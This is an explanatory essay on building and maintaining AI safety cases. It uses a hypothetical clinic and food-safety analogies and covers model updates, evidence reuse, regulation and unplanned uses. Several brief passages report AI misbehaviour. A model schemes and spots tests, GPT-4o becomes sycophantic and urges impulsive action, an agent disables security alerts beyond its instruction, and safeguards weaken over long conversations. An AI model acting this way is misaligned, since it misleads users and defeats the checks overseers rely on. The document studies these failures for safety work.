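Even an honest and thorough developer may be wrong about how its system will behave once people start using it. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons. The first is distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the tests. For example, 20 testers who each spend a 40-hour week trying to defeat a model's safeguards put in 800 hours, while a million users who each spend one minute on it put in almost 17,000. The second is what they call black swans, inputs so rare that no tester happens to try them but common enough that some user eventually will.

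Safety cases are also harder to make for models that recognise tests. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo used a training method to cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. The developer would first need to know whether the model had become more honest or better at spotting the tests, and how often the situations in the tests arise in real use.

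HACCP reduces reliance on advance tests because monitoring and correction continue while the system runs. If the clinic's sorter does worse on real patients than in its trial, the clinic can find out and fix it. Ongoing monitoring and correction don't help with a single irreversible event.

A staged release can also produce evidence from real use before many people are exposed. But evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. A model that behaves well without internet access has had no chance to misuse the internet, so OpenAI's reviewers need new evidence each time they give a model wider access. Clymer and colleagues also propose that auditors keep investigating after approval and withdraw the approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

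The clinic could begin with a month in which the model drafts replies but staff write and send their own, and then compare the two. At 200 replies a day, the model would produce about 4,000 drafts. If none contained a dangerous dose, the clinic could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 in 4,000, which would still allow 37 dangerous drafts a year. The clinic would therefore need the dose check and the clinicians' review from the first day that patients received the model's replies.

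## How model updates undermine limits set for an earlier version

The clinic's safety case covers only the version of the system that the clinic analysed. An update can change the system overnight while every daily reading stays normal. Similarly, suppose the chicken plant's supplier starts delivering larger birds, and staff keep pushing the probe in to the same depth. The probe still reads 165 °F, but the centre of the meat is deeper and cooler than the point it measures, so the reading no longer shows how many bacteria survive.

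### What can change while the readings stay normal

At least six parts of an AI system can change: the model's weights, its system instructions, the filters around it, the tools it can use, the data it retrieves, and the software that runs it. The table gives a hypothetical example of each change at the clinic.

| Part | Change | New danger | Reading that stays normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version sometimes writes doses in words, such as "one and a half tablets" | The dose check can't compare them with the record | The check stops all 20 planted errors, which are in milligrams |
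| System instructions | The manager limits replies to 100 words | Drafts leave out warnings about side effects | Every dose matches the record |
| Filter | The maker of the message sorter retrains it, and unusual descriptions of chest pain now score lower | More emergencies go into the two-day queue | The sorter catches the test messages, which use plain words |
| Tools | The records lookup starts to open attachments | A letter that staff filed under the wrong patient ends up in a reply | The model opens only the sender's record |
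| Retrieved data | The record system lists the total daily dose instead of the size of each dose | A reply tells a patient to take a full day's dose twice a day | Every dose matches the record |
| Serving software | A fault sends some requests to wrongly configured servers | Some drafts contain errors | The morning tests happen to reach healthy servers |

In the clinic's plan, the dose check stopped 48 of the model's 50 wrong doses a year, and two reached patients. If the new version wrote ten of those 48 in words, the check would let them through to the clinicians, who stop 90%, so about three wrong doses a year would reach patients instead of two. The morning test would still give a perfect result, because none of its planted errors are in words. The clinic could add some that are, but only after someone noticed that the new version sometimes writes doses that way.

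Changes to a model's settings, software or instructions can matter as much as changes to its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's coding tool in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long waits made the tool appear frozen. On March 26, it changed the software to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model lost track of why it had done things. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which combined with other instruction changes to make the model's code worse.

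Users complained, but at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the tool reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the tool. The changes did not affect the interface through which other companies call the models directly, so a deployer who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that the model had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Anthropic reversed the first change after 34 days, fixed the second after 15 and reversed the third after four.

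### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI measured the model's performance in mathematics, coding and chat, tested for dangerous answers, and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

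None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go by the positive quantitative results instead.

The A/B test results were especially misleading because the test and the training both relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on these ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If training teaches a model to please people and the test measures how pleased they are, the model can pass because it is sycophantic, which is a common-cause failure of the training and the test.

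OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made its sycophancy clear. The company changed the system instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good.

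Three days is fairly quick, but this problem was noticeable in ordinary conversation. If an update had made a one-in-100,000 error five times as common, few users would have seen the error, and those who did would have had no reason to suspect the update.

OpenAI also found that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually, so testing changes one at a time is not enough. Six changes can be combined in 64 ways, including none of them, which is too many for a developer to test thoroughly. But the developer can test the exact combination it intends to release, then remove one change at a time to see which ones matter.

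### The serving faults that degraded Claude

A model can also get worse without being retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025 in the software and servers that run Claude.

The first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer documents. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so the errors were concentrated on certain people.

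The second fault began on August 25 and occasionally made the model produce out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an answer to an English question. The third came from an attempted repair. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks among the likely ones. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely candidate. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also masked another bug in the shortcut that finds the most likely candidates, and that bug now began to cause errors.

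Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and releases to small groups. These missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also lacked a clear way to connect complaints to particular changes. Its privacy controls slowed the investigation because engineers could not freely read the conversations where the errors had occurred.

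The first fault was hard to see while it affected few requests. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of benchmark questions, but fails 20% when it runs on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Nobody would notice that rise, because the result of a 10,000-question benchmark varies by about 0.3 percentage points through chance. When the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16%, the failure rate would be 11.6%, and the benchmark would probably detect the rise if it ran on the live servers at the right time.

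Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic started investigating only when the reports became more frequent and persistent late in the month, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. It deployed a fix for that fault on September 4, 30 days after the fault appeared, and finished extending the fix to every platform on September 18. It reversed the second fault on September 2 and the third between September 4 and 12. On September 12, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes, so a deployer who relied on that page would have learned this 38 days after the first fault began.

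Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Deployers should also test their live systems. The clinic should send its test messages through the same route as patients' messages, at varying times of day, whether or not anyone has announced a change.

### How much evidence survives an update

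Even a harmless update can leave a developer with too little evidence. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a hazard's rate is below one in 100,000 requires 300,000 reviewed interactions without a failure. Suppose a group of clinics reviews 60,000 interactions with each version of the model before the developer replaces it. If none of this evidence applies to the next version, the clinics can never support a limit below one in 20,000.

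Suppose instead that they count a share *c* of their accumulated evidence after each change. The older evidence shrinks again with every later change, so over many versions the total approaches

60,000 × (1 + *c* + *c*² + ...) = 60,000 / (1 − *c*)

The table shows where this leads if reviewers never find a failure.

| Share carried over | Most evidence the clinics can accumulate | Rate this would support | Versions needed for 300,000 |
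|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Never reached |
| 50% | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | Never reached |
| 80% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Approached but never quite reached |
| 90% | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 7 |
| 100% | No maximum | Keeps improving | 5 |

The clinics therefore need to carry over slightly more than 80% of their old evidence. These figures are for the end of each version's life. On the day of an update, the clinics have just discounted their old evidence and have none for the new version, so to support the claim on that day as well, they would have to carry over at least five sixths, or about 83%.

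Discounting by a fixed share is convenient, but it can hide the main danger of an update, which is a new fault. If there is a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault that causes a dangerous error in one interaction in 1,000, this alone adds one in 10,000 to the expected error rate, ten times the clinics' limit. A million clean interactions with the old version would not reduce that added risk, because the old version didn't have the fault.

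A fairly small number of new tests would largely rule out the fault. If the fault exists, the chance that 3,000 tests of the new version all come back clean is about 5%. If they do, the chance that it exists falls from 10% to just over 0.5%, and its contribution to the expected rate falls to about one in 180,000. New tests are thus good at ruling out large changes, while the old evidence can help show that the rate was low to begin with. Even together, they can miss a smaller change, because an update that doubled the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000 would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests.

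### What could justify carrying evidence over

The best reason for keeping old evidence is that the claim it supports doesn't depend on the part that changed. Ordinary software decides which patient's record the clinic's model may open, so when the developer updates the weights, the clinic can keep all its results from attempts to open other records, provided nobody changed the permissions at the same time. It can keep much less of its evidence about invented facts, because the model itself produces them.

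A side-by-side comparison can justify keeping some of the rest. The clinic could have both versions draft replies to the same 10,000 past messages and ask reviewers to read only the pairs that give different advice, perhaps 500 of them. But even if none of the new drafts contains a new dangerous error, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the update causes such errors in fewer than three messages in 10,000. To make a much stronger claim, it would need to understand what changed and why this should not affect the hazard.

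A history of harmless updates is limited evidence that the next one will be harmless. Ten updates in a row that left a hazard's rate unchanged would still be consistent with one update in four changing it. The history is also less relevant when the next update is larger than the earlier ones or trains the model in a new way.

Similarity to an earlier system is the easiest reason to misuse when arguing that a new one is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Its makers infer that the new tool is also safe because only the interface has changed. The paper warns that such analogies weaken as systems become less alike. They can also fail when systems are close. In Claude Code, changes to a default setting and a few lines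 of instructions were enough to affect how well the same model worked.

### Freezing, staging and re-testing

A deployer can avoid many changes by using a frozen version, one whose weights the developer promises not to alter. All the evidence the clinic gathers then concerns the same weights. But Anthropic's three faults of 2025 were in the software and servers, so freezing the weights would not have prevented them. Medical advice also changes while a frozen model stays the same, and attackers find new ways to mislead it. When the developer retires it, the clinic may have to move forward several versions at once, and can then justify reusing less of its evidence than it could have after each smaller update.

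Buying the same model through another company gives some protection against serving faults. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an article in Tech Trenches, a newsletter for software engineers, notes that two of the three faults never reached Amazon's service, Bedrock. The third affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

Many companies use a gateway, software that switches to another provider when the first one returns an error. The gateway records a bad answer as a success, so it doesn't switch. When it does switch, it replaces the model without warning, so the clinic would need to have validated the backup in advance. The gateway itself can also change. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, that stole its users' credentials.

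In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few users first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can hurt, and it works well for common, visible faults but poorly for rare ones. If the first stage covers 100,000 interactions, there is a 37% chance that it contains no example of a one-in-100,000 hazard, and reviewers could easily miss an example that did occur. Both developers had used small first groups before the incidents in 2025. OpenAI's test users liked the flattering model, which suggests that what a developer measures in a stage matters at least as much as the stage's size.

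Re-testing every claim after every change would take too long, so a deployer can decide in advance which changes trigger which tests. If the clinic edits the model's instructions, it should repeat all tests of the model's output, but it doesn't need to retest the record permissions. If the developer replaces the weights, the clinic should also check that its filters can still read the new version's drafts.

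This approach relies on someone noticing the change and classifying it correctly. Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect a routine adjustment of server traffic with a surge in complaints on the same day. In another case, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations than it had originally used and found that an instruction to be brief had caused a 3% drop in performance. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system instructions.

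The clinic can also test for unannounced changes by sending the same 100 messages every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This would probably reveal a new set of weights. It would be less likely to catch a fault like the one that affected 0.8% of requests. If each message were routed independently, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of the 100 reached the wrong server. But Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so a test that ran as one long conversation might miss the fault.

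### A safety case for updates outside the deployer's control

The clinic's situation is common. *A Structured Approach*, by researchers at Australia's science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, notes that many AI applications depend on models that another company may change without notice. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers can freeze a system after assessing it. The researchers reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

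A reusable argument pattern supports the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. The organisation shows that it followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes, and that the new version has no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks compared with the old one. It also shows that the safety indicators it keeps measuring during use are within bounds it set beforehand. Dated records connect each result to a version and show who approved the revised safety case.

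The first part is hard for deployers, who can't apply a procedure to an update they don't know about. So the clinic should ask the maker of its drafting tool for advance notice of changes, a period when both versions are available, and a way to return to the old one. The clinic can then start its own procedure when the notice arrives.

A new version can also pass the comparison because the test is too small to detect a decline. Suppose the old version drafts a dangerous dose once in 1,000 replies and the new version does so twice. If the clinic tests each version on 1,000 messages, it should expect one error from the old version and two from the new, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A better test would require the clinic to show that the new version's error rate exceeds the old one's by no more than a stated margin. This takes more messages, but a small test would no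 longer make passing easier.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also allow a slow decline. If each update is allowed to make an error up to 5% more common, 15 updates could more than double the error's rate even though each one passed. To prevent this, the clinic should also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the version for which it first set its limits.

The researchers' case study applies their pattern for systems whose correct answers nobody knows, so it does not test their pattern for updates. It examines a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two reviewers of government tenders. On 200 invented tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of a human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the new process is no worse and that agencies can safely adopt it. If these figures are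 the share of tenders on which reviewers disagreed, the difference is less than half a tender, so it is no evidence that the AI is better.

The pilot also illustrates how an update could make a well-chosen measurement misleading. Agreement between the human and the model is a reasonable indicator while they score independently, as they did in the trial. Suppose that in everyday use the model could see the human's scores, and an update made it as sycophantic as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Measured agreement would rise, but the government would no longer be getting an independent second opinion.

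The CSIRO researchers acknowledge that living safety cases are hard to maintain. Live monitoring can produce more evidence than people can review, and organisations lack common standards and reliable software for automatically revising a safety argument when a system changes.

### Automatic release checks

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, software that attaches a machine-readable safety assertion to each part of a system, such as a dataset or a model. Each assertion records the property, the method used to measure it, the result, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. It also includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, so a developer can't accidentally use an old test result for a new model.

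When parts are combined, rules calculate what the new system inherits. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. The developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The framework takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

If the rules require 90%, the update can go ahead, and if they require 95%, the software blocks it. A change triggers new checks only for the parts that depend on it, and Zhao expects a full check of the assertions to take seconds. (Running new tests would take longer.)

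The average can mislead because users don't choose documents at random. If all 2,000 new documents were about blood thinners, a patient who asked about blood thinners would depend on sources that were 80% accurate, while the system's assertion showed 92%. A more basic objection is that separate tests can miss problems with the combined system. Each change OpenAI combined in April 2025 had looked beneficial individually, so a rule that calculated the result from the separate tests would probably have approved the combination. Inherited assertions can help a developer decide what to test, but the developer should still test the assembled system.

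Checking only the affected parts depends on having a complete record of what affects each part. A developer who had not listed server traffic as a factor in answer quality would not have repeated any tests after Anthropic's change of August 29. The hash is also little use to the clinic, which reaches the model over the internet and has no file from which to calculate it.

Under the framework, monitoring continues after release. In the chatbot example, 2% of answers contain factual errors at first. The software alerts engineers if the rate in a sample of 1,000 answers reaches 3%, and restores the previous version if it exceeds 4%. After several weeks the rate reaches 5%, so the software restores the previous version.

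An automatic rollback probably wouldn't help. Zhao attributes the rise to users asking about topics the documents did not cover well, and an older version would handle those questions no better. Rollback is better suited to problems caused by a change in the system than to those caused by a change in its users. The sampling also produces some false alarms, since a system with a true error rate of 2% would reach 3% by chance in about one check in 50.

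Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept and acknowledges that the framework works best for evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For other judgements, he suggests requiring an expert to sign a review before the software allows a release. Such a rule would have given more influence to the OpenAI testers who felt that something was off, if they had been willing to withhold a signature because of that feeling.

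### What the law requires when a model changes

The United States has a procedure for approving some changes to AI in advance, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends these plans for devices that contain AI but does not require them.

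FDA staff explained the procedure in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out how it will develop and test the change and the performance the change must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If a change isn't in the plan or misses its performance target, the manufacturer has to check the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

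For example, the maker of a dose-checking device might plan to retrain it every three months on records from new hospitals, and promise that it will still catch 99.5% of the wrong doses in a protected set of tests. This is close to a HACCP plan for updates, with the performance target as the critical limit. The FDA also guards against slow decline in one of its main routes to approval, where a manufacturer shows that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the existing one as the FDA reviewed it, without any later changes made under its update plan.

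The procedure suits a device with a narrow purpose better than a general-purpose model. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a 2024 FDA draft for all medical devices, under which a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A new version of a general-purpose model may behave differently in many ways its developer never planned. A device maker that builds on another company's model also can't describe an update in advance unless the developer tells it what will change.

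The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk, although the EU is phasing in those rules. A provider must reassess whether a system meets the requirements after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The clinic's message sorter might fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency healthcare triage.

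General-purpose models have separate rules. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, since Anthropic degraded its coding tool with a few lines of instructions and no training.

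The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a safety case. Developers who sign its safety chapter must update their report on a model with systemic risk when they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined their argument that the risk is acceptable. Such changes can include more training, new tools and new ways of using the model. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But the developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office, not to the clinic, so the clinic still has to find out for itself whether its limits work with the new version.

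## Why open-ended use escapes a fixed hazard list

The clinic's limits can stop protecting patients even if the model doesn't change, because people may start using it for something new. Suppose a man who once asked about his sleeping tablets now writes every night about his divorce and gets a friendly reply each morning. The sorter finds no urgent symptoms, the drafts mention no doses, and the model opens only his record. Every reading in the clinic's plan is normal, but the clinic didn't design the plan for this kind of use.

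### What a stated use does for a safety case

Under NACMCF's guidelines, a food company should describe how people will normally use a food and who will eat it, such as the general public, infants or the elderly, before it looks for hazards. Listeria, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator, seldom makes a healthy adult seriously ill, but it can end a pregnancy. A company that supplies maternity wards therefore has more reason to plan for it than one that supplies office canteens.

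Makers of vehicles and machines state an operating domain for the same reason. McDermid and colleagues describe the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

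The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyse a "safety element out of context", meaning a part considered separately from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice, and one of them had advised on an example, a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one at the back and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than the motor had arrangements.

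A developer that can't say how its system will be used or by whom doesn't know when its hazard list is complete or whose safety its limits should protect. It also can't choose representative tests, because it doesn't know what mix of requests they should represent.

### The same models under six conditions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the setting can matter by putting 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models and varying the information supplied with each question. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. A high-risk error counted as dangerously overconfident if the model mostly gave the same answer when the researchers repeated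 the question.

The table gives averages over the 34 models, in percent. The searches used Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

| Information supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Results of a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| As many retrieved passages as the model could take | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
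| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

A hospital that chose between the two kinds of search by accuracy would pick the multi-step search, even though it produced more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. The hospital also couldn't rely on the model's confidence to find the dangerous answers, because with no information supplied, average confidence was 87.8% for high-risk errors and 94.9% for correct answers.

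The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained 8%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the condition, because in two of the six conditions the models received an explanation written by someone who knew the answer, which no hospital could provide for a patient whose diagnosis is unknown. The comparison between the two searches doesn't have this weakness, though multiple-choice questions are still very different from free-form replies to patients.

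For a safety case, the result means a developer's test of the bare model can't establish how safe the model will be in a hospital that adds its own search system. Either the developer would have to know which system the hospital uses, or the hospital would have to repeat the test.

### Tasks that nobody planned for

OpenAI's data on ChatGPT indicate how varied its uses are. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. About a third of messages concerned work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help made up only 4.6% of requests.

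These categories are too broad for a hazard list. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring and how-to advice, so it could cover both a fractions exercise and the wiring of a fuse box. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries more finely, into 165 activities. In the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities made up an average of 56.0% of classified work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The other 155 activities made up nearly half of the messages by then, averaging about 0.3% each.

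The frequency of a use is a poor guide to its danger. In France, legal and regulatory advice made up 4.2% of classified work messages and correcting documents 17.1%, according to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail*, a French news report. A developer that analyzed uses in order of volume would examine document correction before legal advice, although bad legal advice can do much more damage than a missed punctuation error.

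The data also leave out business accounts on the Enterprise plan, the coding tool Codex, and anyone who hasn't declared an age of 18 or over. A developer therefore can't use the data to find hazards to children, who are among those who most need protection.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time and that its users are becoming more diverse. Workers also use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and some of these tasks become routine, according to OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). This can remove the safeguard of an expert user without anyone noticing. For example, a shop owner who asks for a draft contract may sign it with a bad clause that a lawyer could spot.

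Even a hazard on the list can arise in a way nobody expected. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. An analyst could easily have listed "the agent disables security alerts" as a hazard, but would probably not have traced it to an instruction about chat messages.

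Unplanned tasks make the hazard analysis incomplete, and every later step depends on it. Even with STPA, analysts can't identify the danger to the man who writes every night unless they know that patients use the message service for company.

A deployer can at least estimate how much of its use it has never seen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next item in a random sample will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If the clinic sorts 10,000 messages by purpose and finds 40 purposes that came up only once, the chance that the next message has a purpose not yet on the list is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At 50,000 messages a year, the clinic should expect the first one within about two days. The estimate assumes that future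 patients resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new uses are.

### People at high risk and averages that hide them

A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in an uncommon use. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of all messages, and one use makes up 1% of traffic. If all the failures occur in that use, the model fails on 10% of its messages, because 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.10. In general, if the overall failure rate is *F* and a use makes up a share *w* of traffic, the failure rate in that use could be as high as *F*/*w*. The same model could therefore fail on every message in a use that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

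The most dangerous uses can be even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly active users, and the share of messages, that show signs of severe distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
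| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Even with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had six months earlier, 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week. Yet a model that responded badly to every message with signs of suicidal thoughts, and perfectly to everything else, would fail on only 0.05% of messages.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these rough estimates a lot. If its classifier wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% estimated for psychosis and mania.

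Conversations about self-harm and suicide are rare, so OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult ones. The October 2025 update of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of them, according to OpenAI's automated grading, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in real use.

OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 1% to 0.35% or from 20% to 7%, and most people would judge those results very differently. Even experts don't fully agree on what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

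A single critical limit for all traffic protects the average user, but not minorities at high risk. A separate limit for each group would solve this, but it would take a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 messages about suicidal thoughts takes 3,000 such messages without a failure. If these messages make up 0.05% of traffic, a random sample would need about six million messages to include that many. Software can search for the relevant messages instead, but it will most easily find those from people who state their intentions plainly.

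In the study by Wind and colleagues, high-risk errors were similarly concentrated in a few questions. With no information supplied, the models made high-risk errors on an average of 12.0% of questions, but on each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of models made one. Those 15 questions are 7.5% of the test but must account for at least a third of the high-risk errors. A radiology department that mostly saw cases like those would face much more danger than the average indicates.

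A separate limit for one group also requires the system to recognise its members. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who, feeling invincible after two nights without sleep, enthusiastically claims to be able to drive day and night. ChatGPT might not have recognised the danger, or might have interpreted the claim as play. The post also says OpenAI first specified one ideal behaviour for all users and later added protections for those it knew to be under 18. Learning more about users would make such protections more accurate but reduce users' privacy.

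### Conversations that go wrong slowly

The man who writes to the clinic every night may never send a message that looks dangerous by itself. Any danger would come from months of messages that gradually replace his friends. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* cites reviews that found most safety evaluations judge single responses to prompts written by researchers. Multi-turn tests often assume a malicious user, so they are unlikely to include anyone like him.

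Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly give someone a suicide hotline number at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

Anthropic has since recommended testing whole conversations. Its *Building strong safety evaluations*, published in November 2026, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's point that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth.

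Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic example in which a user seems to want help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation makes clear that the user is preparing a romance scam. To test such cases, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can differ each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

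Grading whole conversations instead of single replies can produce a much higher failure rate. Suppose each of a model's replies has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, independent of the others. The model passes 99% of single-message tests, but a 20-reply conversation has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of containing at least one inappropriate reply.

The model in this example is more likely to fail at some point in a long conversation, even though its safeguards never weaken. To find out whether a model's safeguards weaken during a conversation, a developer should compare its failure rate for first replies with its rate for twentieth replies. If the rates are the same, the developer has to improve the model's replies throughout the conversation. If the later rate is higher, limiting the length of conversations might also help.

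Validating a limit on single messages therefore gives no evidence that it protects people over weeks of conversation. Food producers rarely face this problem, since one well-cooked piece of chicken doesn't make the next one more likely to be raw. The clinic can reduce the problem by having its sorter read each patient's last month of messages along with the new one.

Testing conversations also has drawbacks. A test with 20 replies takes at least 20 times as much computation as a test with one, and an AI playing a lonely patient may be more coherent than a real patient. AI models usually grade the results, and Kumari reports that they may overlook harmful information or favour longer responses or models from their own company. Anthropic therefore recommends checking their grades against those of human experts.

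### People who adapt to the safeguards

Unlike salmonella, people can deliberately get around safety tests. In 2008, suppliers in China watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, because the usual test for protein measures nitrogen. The milk passed the test, and six infants died.

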